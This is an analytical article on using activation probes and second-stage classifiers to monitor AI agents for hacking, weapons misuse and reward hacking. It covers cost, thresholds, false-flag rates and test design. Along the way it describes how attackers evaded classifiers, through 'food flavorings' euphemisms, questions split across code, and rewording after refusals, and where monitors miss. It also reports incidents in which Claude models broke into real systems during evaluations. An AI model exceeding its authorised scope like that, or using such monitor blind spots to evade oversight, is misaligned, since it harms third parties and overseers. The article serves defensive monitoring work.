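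Reading every token seems to be worth the trouble. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built classifiers from a few sparse autoencoder features joined by simple logic, such as "feature A or B is active, and C is not." Their software records whether a feature has been active at any point so far, or at least twice, which takes almost no memory. Across 24 tasks on Google's Gemma-2-9B, these classifiers averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a probe that used 16,000 features at one layer and only the last token. Small classifiers limited to the same layer and token were 7.6 points behind the large probe, so access to all layers and tokens closed most of that gap.

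### The claimed delay of under 2%

Goodfire claims that running four probes at once delays the model by less than 2%. The arithmetic a probe does is far too little to cause such a delay. A linear probe takes about two operations per activation, one multiplication and one addition. A language model similarly needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, and each layer passes on 7,168 activations. The ratio is

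$$\frac{2 \times 7{,}168}{2 \times 104{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{14{,}500{,}000}$$

Four linear probes would add about one operation for every 3.6 million the model already does. Increasing the model's computation by 2% would take about 290,000 probes. The table compares this added computation with that of other designs.

| Component | Operations per token | Share of Kimi K3's operations |
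|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14,336 | 0.000007% |
| Attention probe (two layers of 100 units, as for Gemini) | 1.5 million | 0.0007% |
| Sparse autoencoder with 57,344 patterns | 820 million | 0.4% |
| Separate model with 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 7.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 208 billion | 100% |

The sparse autoencoder in the table has eight patterns per activation, the ratio Goodfire used in its work for Rakuten. It requires by far the most computation of the probe inputs here, though a monitor that needs only a few patterns can skip the rest, as Spanioli and David's monitor does.

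If the arithmetic is negligible, any significant delay must come from moving data and starting operations. LMSYS describes decoding for a single user as a problem of "launch-count and latency". When it first got Kimi K3 running, each token required hundreds of tiny operations. Small reductions in this overhead can matter more than faster arithmetic. vLLM cut a bookkeeping step from 870 microseconds to 34, which reduced the total delay by 6%.

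LMSYS reached 112.5 tokens per second for a single user without speculative decoding, or about 8.9 milliseconds per token. A 2% delay would be about 0.18 milliseconds, which four probes could easily exceed if each started several operations or made the model wait for a copy to reach the main computer. Combining the probes into one operation would be faster, since four lists of weights can be applied to the same activations together. LMSYS also found that saving a microsecond in work that ran alongside other work shortened the step by only about a tenth of a microsecond, compared with a full microsecond when all the chips were waiting for one another. A probe that runs alongside the model should therefore add much less delay than its own running time.

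Computing the score on the chip also helps because only the score, a few bytes per token, then has to be copied to the main computer. At the highest throughput LMSYS reports, eight chips handle about 21,000 tokens per second. Copying the activations at that rate would mean moving about 0.3 gigabytes per second for one layer, or about 28 gigabytes per second for all 93.

Other measurements make Goodfire's figure of under 2% added delay for four probes plausible, if the probes are well built. Yu and colleagues measured an average overhead of 6% in live serving, but their system exports the internal states themselves, which is much more data than a score. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their small classifiers at once inside vLLM and kept 97–98% of normal throughput. Throughput is the total work done for all users, so it isn't quite the same as the delay for one user, and neither team tested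 Goodfire's software. Goodfire's figure would be most impressive for a single user, because each step is then shortest and any fixed delay takes up the largest share of it.

### The Rakuten deployment

Goodfire had already run probes on live traffic for Rakuten. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Rakuten wanted to remove this data before processing the messages further. The detector had to be efficient enough to check every message and miss very little. It also had to label individual tokens so that Rakuten could cut out a phone number and keep the rest of the sentence. Goodfire's Mark Bissell told Latent Space that the way Japanese text breaks into tokens caused many bugs.

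Goodfire ran a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same messages as the model that answered users, and applied its probes to the smaller model's activations at layer 12. This works even when the main model is closed, because the second model needs only the text. But it requires a full run of the smaller model, and the smaller model's activations can't show how the main model represents what it is doing.

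Goodfire trained its probes on synthetic messages. On real messages, the probes that used sparse autoencoder features performed much better than those that used raw activations. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, attributed this largely to noisy data. On English text alone, the probes that used raw activations did better.

The feature-based probe achieved an F1 score of 96%. This score combines how much of the personal data a detector finds with how often its labels are right. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to do the same job. The activations evidently contained information that didn't reliably appear in the model's answers. A small conventional text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and better at finding at least half of each item.

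Finding a phone number is much easier than recognizing an intrusion, since the evidence is usually within a few words. Goodfire could therefore split messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens. It did so partly because activations tend to grow as a text gets longer, which can make probes less reliable. A monitor for agents can't avoid this problem by splitting the text, because the evidence it needs may be thousands of tokens apart.

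## Second review, automatic responses and total cost

A probe takes little enough compute to score every exchange, but the scores are useful only if high ones lead to action. In Goodfire's system, a second model reviews the cases that a probe flags. The system then responds as the customer has chosen, by logging the case, sending it to a person or refusing to continue.

### What the second model has to read

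In the thirteenth exchange, for example, the agent that found a password while investigating a slow server generates a command to log in to another machine, and the probe's score rises above the threshold. The score comes without an explanation, so the second model has to work out from the text whether anything is wrong. To do that, it needs the developer's instruction, the file where the agent found the password, and the login command.

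Anthropic's earlier safeguards judged the prompt and the response separately, and its researchers saw how much context matters when they attacked them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who got the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so the response looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Other attackers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. The researchers then tried a classifier that read each response with its prompt. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, though the counts are small. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

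A second model that reads only text may also dismiss a correct flag if the activations reflect that the password belongs to somebody else but nothing in the text does. It would help to give the second model the probe's score, along with facts that neither the probe nor the transcript contains, such as a list of the machines the agent may use.

### Logging, human review and refusal

Logging is the mildest response. A false flag takes up a little storage and slightly reduces the user's privacy, because the company keeps a harmless conversation it might otherwise have deleted. But the company can use that conversation as a hard negative, which is ideal for retraining the probe. Logging doesn't stop an intrusion, even when the monitor flags it. If the monitor misses one, the company loses evidence it could have used to close the attacker's account or look for related sessions.

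The company can't tell from a log of flagged sessions how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. To estimate that, it would have to check a large random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful and the monitor misses seven. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions would have only about a 7% chance of including any of them.

With human review, someone has to spend time checking each false flag. At a false-positive rate of 5.5%, a company with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would get 55 false flags a day. If each took 15 minutes to check, that would be almost 14 hours of work. A second model that correctly dismissed nine out of ten would reduce this to less than an hour and a half. If the monitor misses a harmful session, nobody reviews it, and managers who know that people check the flags may assume that someone would have noticed the harm. Human review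 is also slow. The login takes seconds, so a reviewer can prevent it only if the software pauses the agent. Every false flag would then also leave a developer waiting.

Refusal can prevent harm without waiting for a person, but it makes false flags much more disruptive. A mistaken refusal near the end of a forty-exchange session could waste most of the earlier work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an idea of how low the false-flag rate has to be. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, and the researchers considered this a limit on its practical use. Goodfire's 5.5% is a rate per session, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a second model would have to dismiss about 93% of the false flags to bring 5.5% down to 0.38%.

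With refusal, a miss allows the harm the monitor was supposed to prevent, and attackers can try again. They also learn from a refusal that their attempt failed, which they wouldn't learn from silent logging. If each reworded attempt had an independent 93% chance of detection, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 52% chance of getting at least one through. Rewordings of the same request are likely to get similar scores, so the attempts wouldn't be independent. Even so, a customer who chooses refusal should also log the attempts and close accounts that keep making them.

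The best response therefore depends on the behavior. Logging may be enough for reward hacking if someone checks the agent's work before using it. Refusal makes more sense for weapons, because a person who reads the log the next day can't take the instructions back. Hacking is a harder case, because stopping an authorized security test could be expensive, but letting an intruder continue could be worse. Pausing the agent while a person checks its permissions is probably the best compromise, if the second model dismisses enough false flags to keep the pauses rare.

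### The two-threshold rule

A cascade doesn't have to send every flag to the second model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and sent only the uncertain cases between them to a language model. If $s$ is the probe's score and $R$ is the second model's verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the final decision is

$$D = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ R & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ 1 & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

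The probe decides the clear cases alone. This saves money, and it can also make the cascade more accurate than the second model would be if it read everything.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 exchanges are harmful. The probe gives 9,000 a low score, including 2 harmful ones, and 70 a high score, including 68 harmful ones. The other 930, including 30 harmful ones, fall in between, and the probe would misclassify one in five of those 930. Suppose also that the second model wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and misses 10% of harmful ones, whatever the probe's score. The table compares four arrangements, including one in which the second model reviews every exchange scoring above the lower threshold.

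| Arrangement | Exchanges the second model reads | False flags | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 182 | 8 |
| Second model alone | 10,000 | 99 | 10 |
| Cascade that reviews uncertain cases | 930 | 11 | 5 |
| Cascade that reviews every flag | 1,000 | 9 | 12 |

Used alone, the second model makes 90 of its 99 false flags on exchanges with low probe scores. Its error rate there is only 1%, but there are 9,000 such exchanges, and the probe classifies almost all of them correctly. The second model would also miss about 7 of the 68 harmful exchanges with high scores. The cascade that sends only uncertain cases to the second model avoids these errors.

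This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If the second model's false flags all fell among the uncertain cases, the probe couldn't prevent any of them. Kramár and colleagues found that their selected probe missed fewer ready-made jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but more attacks disguised as stories. Their cascade sent Flash only about 8% of cases and had a lower error than Flash alone, though the error margins were wide. Sending Flash more cases made the results worse.

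The best thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $p$ be the share of exchanges with a given score that are harmful, and let $c$ be the number of false flags that one miss is worth. The second model has a false-positive rate of $f$ and misses a share $m$ of harmful exchanges. Letting an exchange through costs $cp$ on average, flagging it without review costs $1-p$, and reviewing it costs $cpm + (1-p)f$, ignoring the price of the review. Letting it through is therefore better than reviewing it when

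$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{f}{c(1-m)}$$

and flagging it without review is better when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1-f}{cm}$$

With the error rates in the example and $c = 1$, the second model should review exchanges whose chance of being harmful is between about 1.1% and 91%. If a miss is as bad as 100 false flags, the range becomes about 0.011% to 9%. In the example, 2 of the 9,000 low-scoring exchanges are harmful, or about 0.022%. This is above the new lower limit, so the second model should review that group too, and a customer guarding against weapons could lose much of the cascade's saving. Above 9%, the rule flags exchanges without a second review, even when they are probably harmless, because the second model's 10% chance of missing a harmful one is now the bigger risk. That would be hard to accept if each flag led to a refusal, but it might be fine if each led to human review.

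### Reviewing every flag

Goodfire's system, in which a second model reviews what the probe flags, resembles the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. There, the first classifier either lets an exchange through or sends it to the second stage. Because it can't refuse an exchange itself, it can raise many more false flags than users would tolerate as refusals. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

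The drawback is that either stage can miss an attack. If the first stage detects a share $d_1$ of attacks and the second confirms a share $d_2$ of those, the cascade detects

$$d = d_1 d_2$$

If the 93% in Goodfire's test was the detection rate of the probes alone, a second model that confirmed 95% of the correct flags would reduce it to about 88%. In the example above, reviewing every flag instead of only the uncertain cases prevents 2 false flags but causes about 7 more misses. That may be worthwhile when a flag leads directly to a refusal, but it seems less so when a person will check the case anyway.

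Anthropic's final design uses a linear probe as the first stage and combines a probe with an external classifier in the second, so a strong signal in the activations can still affect the final decision when the text looks innocent. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the combination can be more robust than either classifier alone, because the two seem to pick up on different signs of harm.

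In the same work, the first stage of the version without probes was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage to run on the same traffic. For every $100 it would have cost to run the second stage on all traffic, the first stage cost about $33 and the second, which ran on a tenth of the traffic, cost about $10. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, and making it free would have cut the total by a factor of about 4.3. The final design cut it by a factor of 8, so some of the saving must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from sending fewer exchanges to the second stage.

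### The cost of a million exchanges

Goodfire puts the cost of monitoring about one million Kimi K3 exchanges at roughly $185 with its probes, $5,420 with the cheaper of two external monitors and $200,000 with the premium one. The cheaper external monitor therefore costs about 29 times as much as the probes, and the premium one about 1,080 times as much.

News coverage does not say whether the $185 includes the second model's review. If it doesn't, the total for $N$ exchanges is

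$$C = N(c_{\text{probe}} + r\,c_{\text{review}})$$

where $r$ is the share of exchanges that go to review and the other two symbols are prices per exchange. If 5.5% of exchanges went to review, this would add about $298 at the cheaper monitor's price or $11,000 at the premium one's.

| Arrangement | Cost per million exchanges | Multiple of the probes' cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probes alone | $185 | 1 |
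| Probes, with the cheaper monitor reviewing 5.5% | $483 | 2.6 |
| Cheaper monitor on everything | $5,420 | 29 |
| Probes, with the premium monitor reviewing 5.5% | $11,185 | 60 |
| Premium monitor on everything | $200,000 | 1,080 |

With review included, the cascade is about 11 times cheaper than running the same external monitor on everything for the cheaper monitor, and about 18 times cheaper for the premium one. Without review, the figures are 29 and 1,080. Most of the cascade's cost is review, so reducing false flags would save more than making the probes cheaper. Probes with premium review would cost about twice as much as running the cheaper monitor on everything.

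However, the 5.5% is a share of sessions, not of exchanges. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, a blogger's account of using the model in Anthropic's coding agent, records 115 requests costing $7.18 in total. If every session were that long and harmless, a million exchanges would make up about 8,700 sessions, and the monitors would flag about 480 of them. If the second model read only one exchange from each flagged session, the review would cost less than $3 at the lower price or about $96 at the premium price. If it read all 115 exchanges in each, the cost would return to $298 or $11,000.

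The cost could also be higher. Long sessions give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm, so flagged sessions may be longer than average. If they were twice as long, reviewing them in full would cover 11% of exchanges and cost about $596 or $22,000. Real attacks would also add to the cost, though probably not by much if they are rare.

The amount of text in each exchange also affects the total cost. The requests in the blogger's session averaged about 119,000 tokens and the responses about 700, because the agent's software kept sending the conversation back to the model. An external monitor that read every request in full would repeatedly process the same text. A second model that read the finished transcript once would avoid most of this repetition, but it would be too late to refuse any requests.

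In the blogger's session, the model cost about 6 cents per request, so a million requests would cost about $62,000. Goodfire's probes, at $185, would add 0.3% to that and the cheaper monitor about 9%, while the premium monitor would cost more than three times as much as the model itself. One coding session may not be typical, but few companies would pay that much to monitor all their traffic, so the cheaper monitor is the probes' more realistic competitor.

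Having people check the flags could cost almost as much as running the cheaper monitor on everything. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of the 480 flagged sessions, at $40 an hour, that would cost about $4,800. If a cheaper monitor checked those sessions first and correctly dismissed nine-tenths of them, it would save about $4,300 of that and cost at most $298. Having the premium monitor reread every exchange in those sessions would cost $11,000, more than paying people to check them all.

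A customer can also start from a budget. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) treats the choice of which cases to send to a costlier model as two problems. One is to get the best safety performance within a set limit on reviews, and the other is to reach a set level of safety with as few reviews as possible. In both, the customer also sets an acceptable chance of missing the target. At Goodfire's prices, a budget of $500 per million exchanges would leave $315 after the probes, enough for the cheaper monitor to review about 5.8% of exchanges or the premium one about 0.16%.

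These guarantees assume that cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Exchanges within an agent's session aren't independent, and attackers change their methods. A review budget based on last month's traffic could therefore run out during an attack, when review matters most. A customer who wanted refusals would need to decide in advance whether the system should block or allow flagged exchanges once the budget runs out.

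These prices don't measure how many attacks each monitor catches. A monitor that costs 29 times as much could be worth it if it caught attacks the probes missed, especially attacks involving weapons. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses a method that would help settle this. For each set of tasks, it compares a monitor based on what an observer could see, a probe, and a combination of the two. In its tests on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for agents that use tools, the text-based monitor is deliberately strong. It uses the words of the visible history, information about the tools, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions of how the session will turn out. The probe reads one layer of a smaller Qwen model at the last token of the request, before the model responds. If the combination does no better than the text-based monitor, the activations have added nothing useful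 to the prediction. The study reports computing requirements separately, so a probe isn't rated as more accurate because it needs less computation. The same test on Kimi K3 would show whether Goodfire's probes detect anything that the $5,420 monitor can't, or only detect the same things for less money.

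## What the Kimi K3 test figures mean

In Goodfire's test on Kimi K3, the probes caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless sessions for review. Both figures seem to describe the probes alone, before the second model confirms or dismisses any flags, because the harmless sessions were flagged "for review". News coverage of the release gives no such figures for weapons misuse or reward hacking, so the test is evidence about only one of the three behaviors that customers can monitor.

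### How many flags are correct

A customer who turns on the hacking monitor will want to know how many of its flags are real attacks. The two rates alone can't answer this, because it also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of sessions is malicious, and the monitor has detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$q = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

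If one session in 1,000 is malicious, a million sessions include 1,000 attacks, of which the monitor catches 930 and misses 70. The other 999,000 sessions are harmless, and the monitor flags 5.5% of them, or about 54,900. About 1.7% of the flags are therefore correct, so a reviewer would have to open about 60 flagged sessions to find one attack. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of attack.

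| Malicious sessions | Attacks caught per million sessions | Attacks missed | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93,000 | 7,000 | 49,500 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 700 | 54,450 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 70 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 7 | 54,995 | 0.17% |

The number of false flags hardly changes, while the number of attacks falls tenfold from each row to the next.

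The calculation is simpler in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by $d/f$, about 17 here, whatever the odds were before. Half of all flags are therefore correct when about one session in 18 is malicious. The absence of a flag divides the odds by about 13.5, so if one session in 1,000 is malicious, about one unflagged session in 13,500 is.

Computer security teams have long had this problem with ordinary intrusion alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how teams maintain their detection rules, cites Axelsson's finding that when intrusions are very rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts. It also cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security operations center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% came from activity that matched the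 rule but had a legitimate business reason.

A further 27% of the alerts were for failed attacks. Whether those count as correct depends on what the alarm is for. A team looking for compromised machines can ignore them, but a company that hosts an AI model would probably want to know about a user whose attack failed. By that standard, about 27% of the alerts were correct instead of 0.01%. Goodfire's 93% similarly depends on whether the test counted every attempted intrusion as malicious or only the successful ones.

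Teams often deal with false alerts by writing exclusions, which stop a rule from alerting on known harmless activity. These exclusions pile up and stay in place, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet*. A customer who got 55,000 false flags might similarly exempt its own security staff from the hacking monitor. An intruder who took over one of those accounts could then use the model without triggering that monitor.

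### Refusal and second review

If one session in 1,000 is malicious, a system that refused to continue after every flag would cut off about 59 harmless sessions for each attack it stopped, which hardly any customer would accept. If one in 10 were malicious, it would cut off about one harmless session for every two attacks. Few companies have that rate across all their traffic, but one might see it among accounts its investigators already suspect. It could automatically refuse flagged sessions from those accounts and send flagged sessions from all others to a second review.

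A second flag on the same account adds less evidence of malice than the first, because both may have the same harmless cause. Someone who tests clients' networks for a living, for example, may trigger the monitor every day. Two flags would raise the chance of malice from 0.1% to about 22% only if they were independent.

Having a second model review the flags helps a lot, but it must be very accurate if confirmed flags lead to refusals. Suppose the second model confirms 95% of the correct flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones. At one attack in 1,000 sessions, it would confirm about 884 correct flags and 5,495 false ones, so about 14% of the confirmed flags would be correct. If it dismissed 99% of the false flags, that share would rise to about 62%. For nine in ten refusals to be correct, it would have to dismiss about 99.8% of the false flags, leaving 98 out of 54,945.

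A model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions as attacks may make the same mistake on far more than 1% of the ordinary sessions that a probe has already flagged.

A very low share of correct flags matters much less when software reviews the flags and nobody has to wait for the result. Anthropic described such a search in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, and Claude reviewed them all. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, a rate that was acceptable for an investigation but would be far too low for refusing requests.

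The history of that search also shows how hard it is to find what a monitor has missed. Anthropic had earlier searched for transcripts with possible internet access and found three of the incidents by scanning the roughly 141,000 results. It found the fourth only after noticing, while collecting material for outside investigators, that the search had overlooked some transcripts.

### Moving the threshold

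The 93% and 5.5% rates describe the probes at one threshold. A higher threshold would miss more attacks, and a lower one would raise more false flags. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed, and a single pair of rates gives little information about that distribution.

Two imaginary monitors show how much can vary. In both, the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of malicious sessions follow another bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then at threshold $\tau$

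$$d = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}\right), \qquad f = 1-\Phi(\tau)$$

Monitor A has $\mu = 3.07$ and $\sigma = 1$. Monitor B has $\mu = 4.55$ and $\sigma = 2$, as might happen if some attacks were blatant and others subtle. With a threshold of 1.60, both detect 93% of attacks and flag 5.5% of harmless sessions, but their results differ at other thresholds.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate, monitor A | Detection rate, monitor B |
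|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 77% |
| 1% | 77% | 87% |
| 5.5% | 93% | 93% |
| 10% | 96% | 95% |

A customer who wanted automatic refusals would prefer monitor B. If one session in 1,000 were an attack and each monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions, about 43% of B's flags would be correct, compared with 33% of A's, and B would catch far more attacks. Monitor A would be better for a customer who wanted to miss almost nothing, because to detect 99% of attacks it would have to flag about 23% of harmless sessions, compared with about 54% for B. Goodfire's probes could resemble either monitor, or neither. Three or four more pairs of detection and false-positive rates, at thresholds suited to different uses, would largely resolve this.

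Results from a different probe illustrate how steep the trade-off between missed leaks and false alarms can be. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests whether a probe can detect the moment an agent gives in to an attempt to recruit it to leak information. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of exchanges in harmless control sessions, the probe caught most of the leaking exchanges in the development data and about half of those in the later test. However, because each session had many exchanges, the probe also flagged at least one exchange in a sizeable share of the sessions in which the agent refused to leak. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of whole control sessions, it caught only about a third of leaking sessions before the first leak.

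Goodfire's 5.5% is also a rate per session, so the stricter of those two thresholds is the closer comparison. The leak test's one-third is far below Goodfire's 93%, but the two tests cover different behaviors. The leak test also counted a flag only if it came before the leak, while Goodfire's figure may include flags that came after the harm had occurred.

### Sample size

A percentage from a small test can be well off by chance alone. A common way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. If a monitor detects a share $\hat d$ of $n$ attacks, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

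$$\frac{\hat d + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If Goodfire's probes caught 93 of 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 86% to 97%. With the same rate on 1,000 attacks, it narrows to about 91% to 94%. At the bottom of the wider range, the monitor would miss about 14% of attacks, twice the 7% it would miss at the headline rate.

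News coverage doesn't give the number of sessions, and readers can't work it out from the rounded percentages. The 93% figure could come from as few as 14 attacks, with 13 caught, and the 5.5% figure from as few as 55 harmless sessions, with three flagged. Goodfire probably used many more than that.

| Possible test | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 14 attacks caught | 93% | 69% to 99% |
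| 93 of 100 attacks caught | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| 930 of 1,000 attacks caught | 93% | 91% to 94% |
| 3 of 55 harmless sessions flagged | 5.5% | 1.9% to 15% |
| 11 of 200 harmless sessions flagged | 5.5% | 3.1% to 9.6% |
| 55 of 1,000 harmless sessions flagged | 5.5% | 4.2% to 7.1% |

The uncertainty in the false-positive rate matters more for planning. Because the test included only 200 harmless sessions, a customer with a million sessions could get anywhere from about 31,000 to 96,000 false flags, and the cost of reviewing them would also vary about threefold.

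These intervals assume that the sessions are independent, which is often untrue of agent tests. A tester may write ten attack scenarios and run each one 100 times. The runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than 1,000 separate attacks. If $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the test is worth about

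$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent sessions. With $m = 100$ and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 sessions are worth about 33, and the interval around 93% widens to 79% to 98%. Anthropic's four incidents include a small example of such clustering. They involved seven runs in total, but four of those were runs of one evaluation in which the same model attacked the same target.

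Other published figures on Kimi K3 come with error margins. In July 2026, British and American government institutes measured how often Kimi K3 and other models could turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a 95% interval for each result. Goodfire could provide the same information for its figures by publishing the number of malicious sessions and the number of harmless ones.

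### What else a reader would need to know

Even a large test can mislead if its sessions don't resemble real use. News coverage of the Goodfire test identifies the model, the behavior and the unit of counting. It leaves out where the sessions came from, who labeled them, whether the harmless ones included legitimate security work, whether the attackers adapted to the monitor, and at what point in a session the monitor raised its flags.

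Of these, legitimate security work probably has the largest effect on the 5.5%. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) notes that false positives in production "are rarely random" and mostly come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, so its simulated company includes such work. In one kind of case, an engineer responding to an emergency obtains special access and runs commands on live systems, which leaves 20 to 70 events across six sources of records. Each look-alike has its own label, so the researchers can trace every false positive to a cause. They can also change one property of the simulated company at a time.

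If the developer had given it permission, the agent that logs in to a second machine while repairing a slow server would be a good harmless look-alike for testing Goodfire's monitor. A test could include the same session with and without that permission.

The mix of harmless sessions can change the false-positive rate by more than a factor of ten. Suppose 10% of the harmless sessions in the test were security work, and the monitor flagged 46% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be

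$$0.10 \times 46\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 5.5\%$$

A company where security work made up 1% of sessions would then have a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, and a security firm where it made up 80% would have a rate of about 37%. If the test contained no security work, the 5.5% would come entirely from ordinary sessions, and the rate on security work could be much higher. Kramár and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting nine separate error rates for their Gemini probes, four for kinds of harmless text and five for kinds of attack.

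The source of the sessions also matters for the detection rate. If the attacks came from hacking exercises and the harmless sessions from office work, a program that only counted words might do nearly as well as a probe. Goodfire could check this by running such a program on the same sessions and publishing its score.

Testers can also inflate a score unintentionally by using the test data to make choices. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audits tests of intrusion detectors that analyze records of computer activity. In many of these tests, researchers saved several versions of a detector during training and reported the one that did best on the test. For two systems, using the final version instead lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the audit's main comparison of 30 configurations, the score fell in 26, though the median drop was only 0.032. The audit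 also found that setting a threshold on harmless validation data doesn't guarantee a stable number of false alarms later. Kramár and colleagues kept their training, validation and test prompts separate and drew the test prompts from different distributions. It's unclear from news coverage whether Goodfire did anything similar.

Test sessions are hard to label because whether one is malicious can depend on facts outside it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company as an exercise but attacked a real one with a similar name. Someone reading the transcript could easily label it a legitimate exercise. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If experienced investigators can revise their view after months of work, a quick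 label on a test session may well be wrong.

Wrong labels can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. If 1% of the sessions labeled harmless were attacks and the monitor caught 93% of those, its true false-positive rate would be about 4.6% instead of 5.5%. But if a language model assigned the labels, the test would partly measure how well the probes agreed with that model, even where it was wrong.

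A test with fixed attacks also can't measure how well the monitor works when attackers change their methods in response to it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt in this way. Unless Goodfire's testers could see which attempts were flagged and try again, 93% is better read as the detection rate for attackers who don't know about the monitor or don't try to evade it.

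A per-session rate also counts a flag on the last exchange as a success, even if the intruder copied a database an hour earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an early flag would have left plenty of time to intervene and a late one almost none. The share of attacks flagged before the first harmful action would be a more useful figure, and *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* counts its leaks this way.

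### Repeating the test

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication. Kimi K3's parameters are public, so another laboratory could train its own hacking probes on the model and test them. That would show what such probes can do on Kimi K3, but testing Goodfire's own probes requires access to its product.

Moonshot has also released a new version of the model since the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was out by late October, when Lambert (2026) discussed it in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. The published rates may not hold for the new version, because a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. Goodfire would have to at least recheck its probes on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and probably retrain them.

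A customer can measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic without labeling anything. The share of all sessions that the monitor flags is

$$F = f + \pi(d - f)$$

If one session in 1,000 is malicious, Goodfire's figures give an $F$ of about 5.6%, almost the same as $f$. A company could therefore get a good estimate of how many false flags to expect from its own mix of work by logging flags for a week without any automatic response. Measuring the detection rate takes more effort, because real attacks are too rare to provide a large enough sample. The company would have to stage its own attacks, perhaps by hiring testers to attack its machines through the model and letting them adapt when they were caught. If the detection rate were close to 93%, a hundred varied attempts would measure it to within about five percentage points.

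## How probes have performed at other laboratories

Nobody has published such measurements for Goodfire's monitors, so the closest evidence is Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study covers offensive hacking, which is the behavior Goodfire tested, and reports nine error rates for each of 16 classifiers. Google DeepMind also used the findings when it added probes to Gemini products.

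### The Gemini test

Each classifier had to decide, from the prompt alone, whether a user was asking for help with a cyberattack. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different from the training data. Their study is mainly about distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on.

For example, the ordinary prompts used in training included traffic from one Google product, while the 33,132 in the test were all coding prompts, and the real traffic among them came from another product. The team chose each probe's threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding. The long inputs differed more from the training data. To make them, the team surrounded short requests, some harmless and some harmful, with whole repositories of open-source code. It trained on no long inputs, except in one comparison. It also left ready-made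 jailbreaks and attacks disguised as stories out of training.

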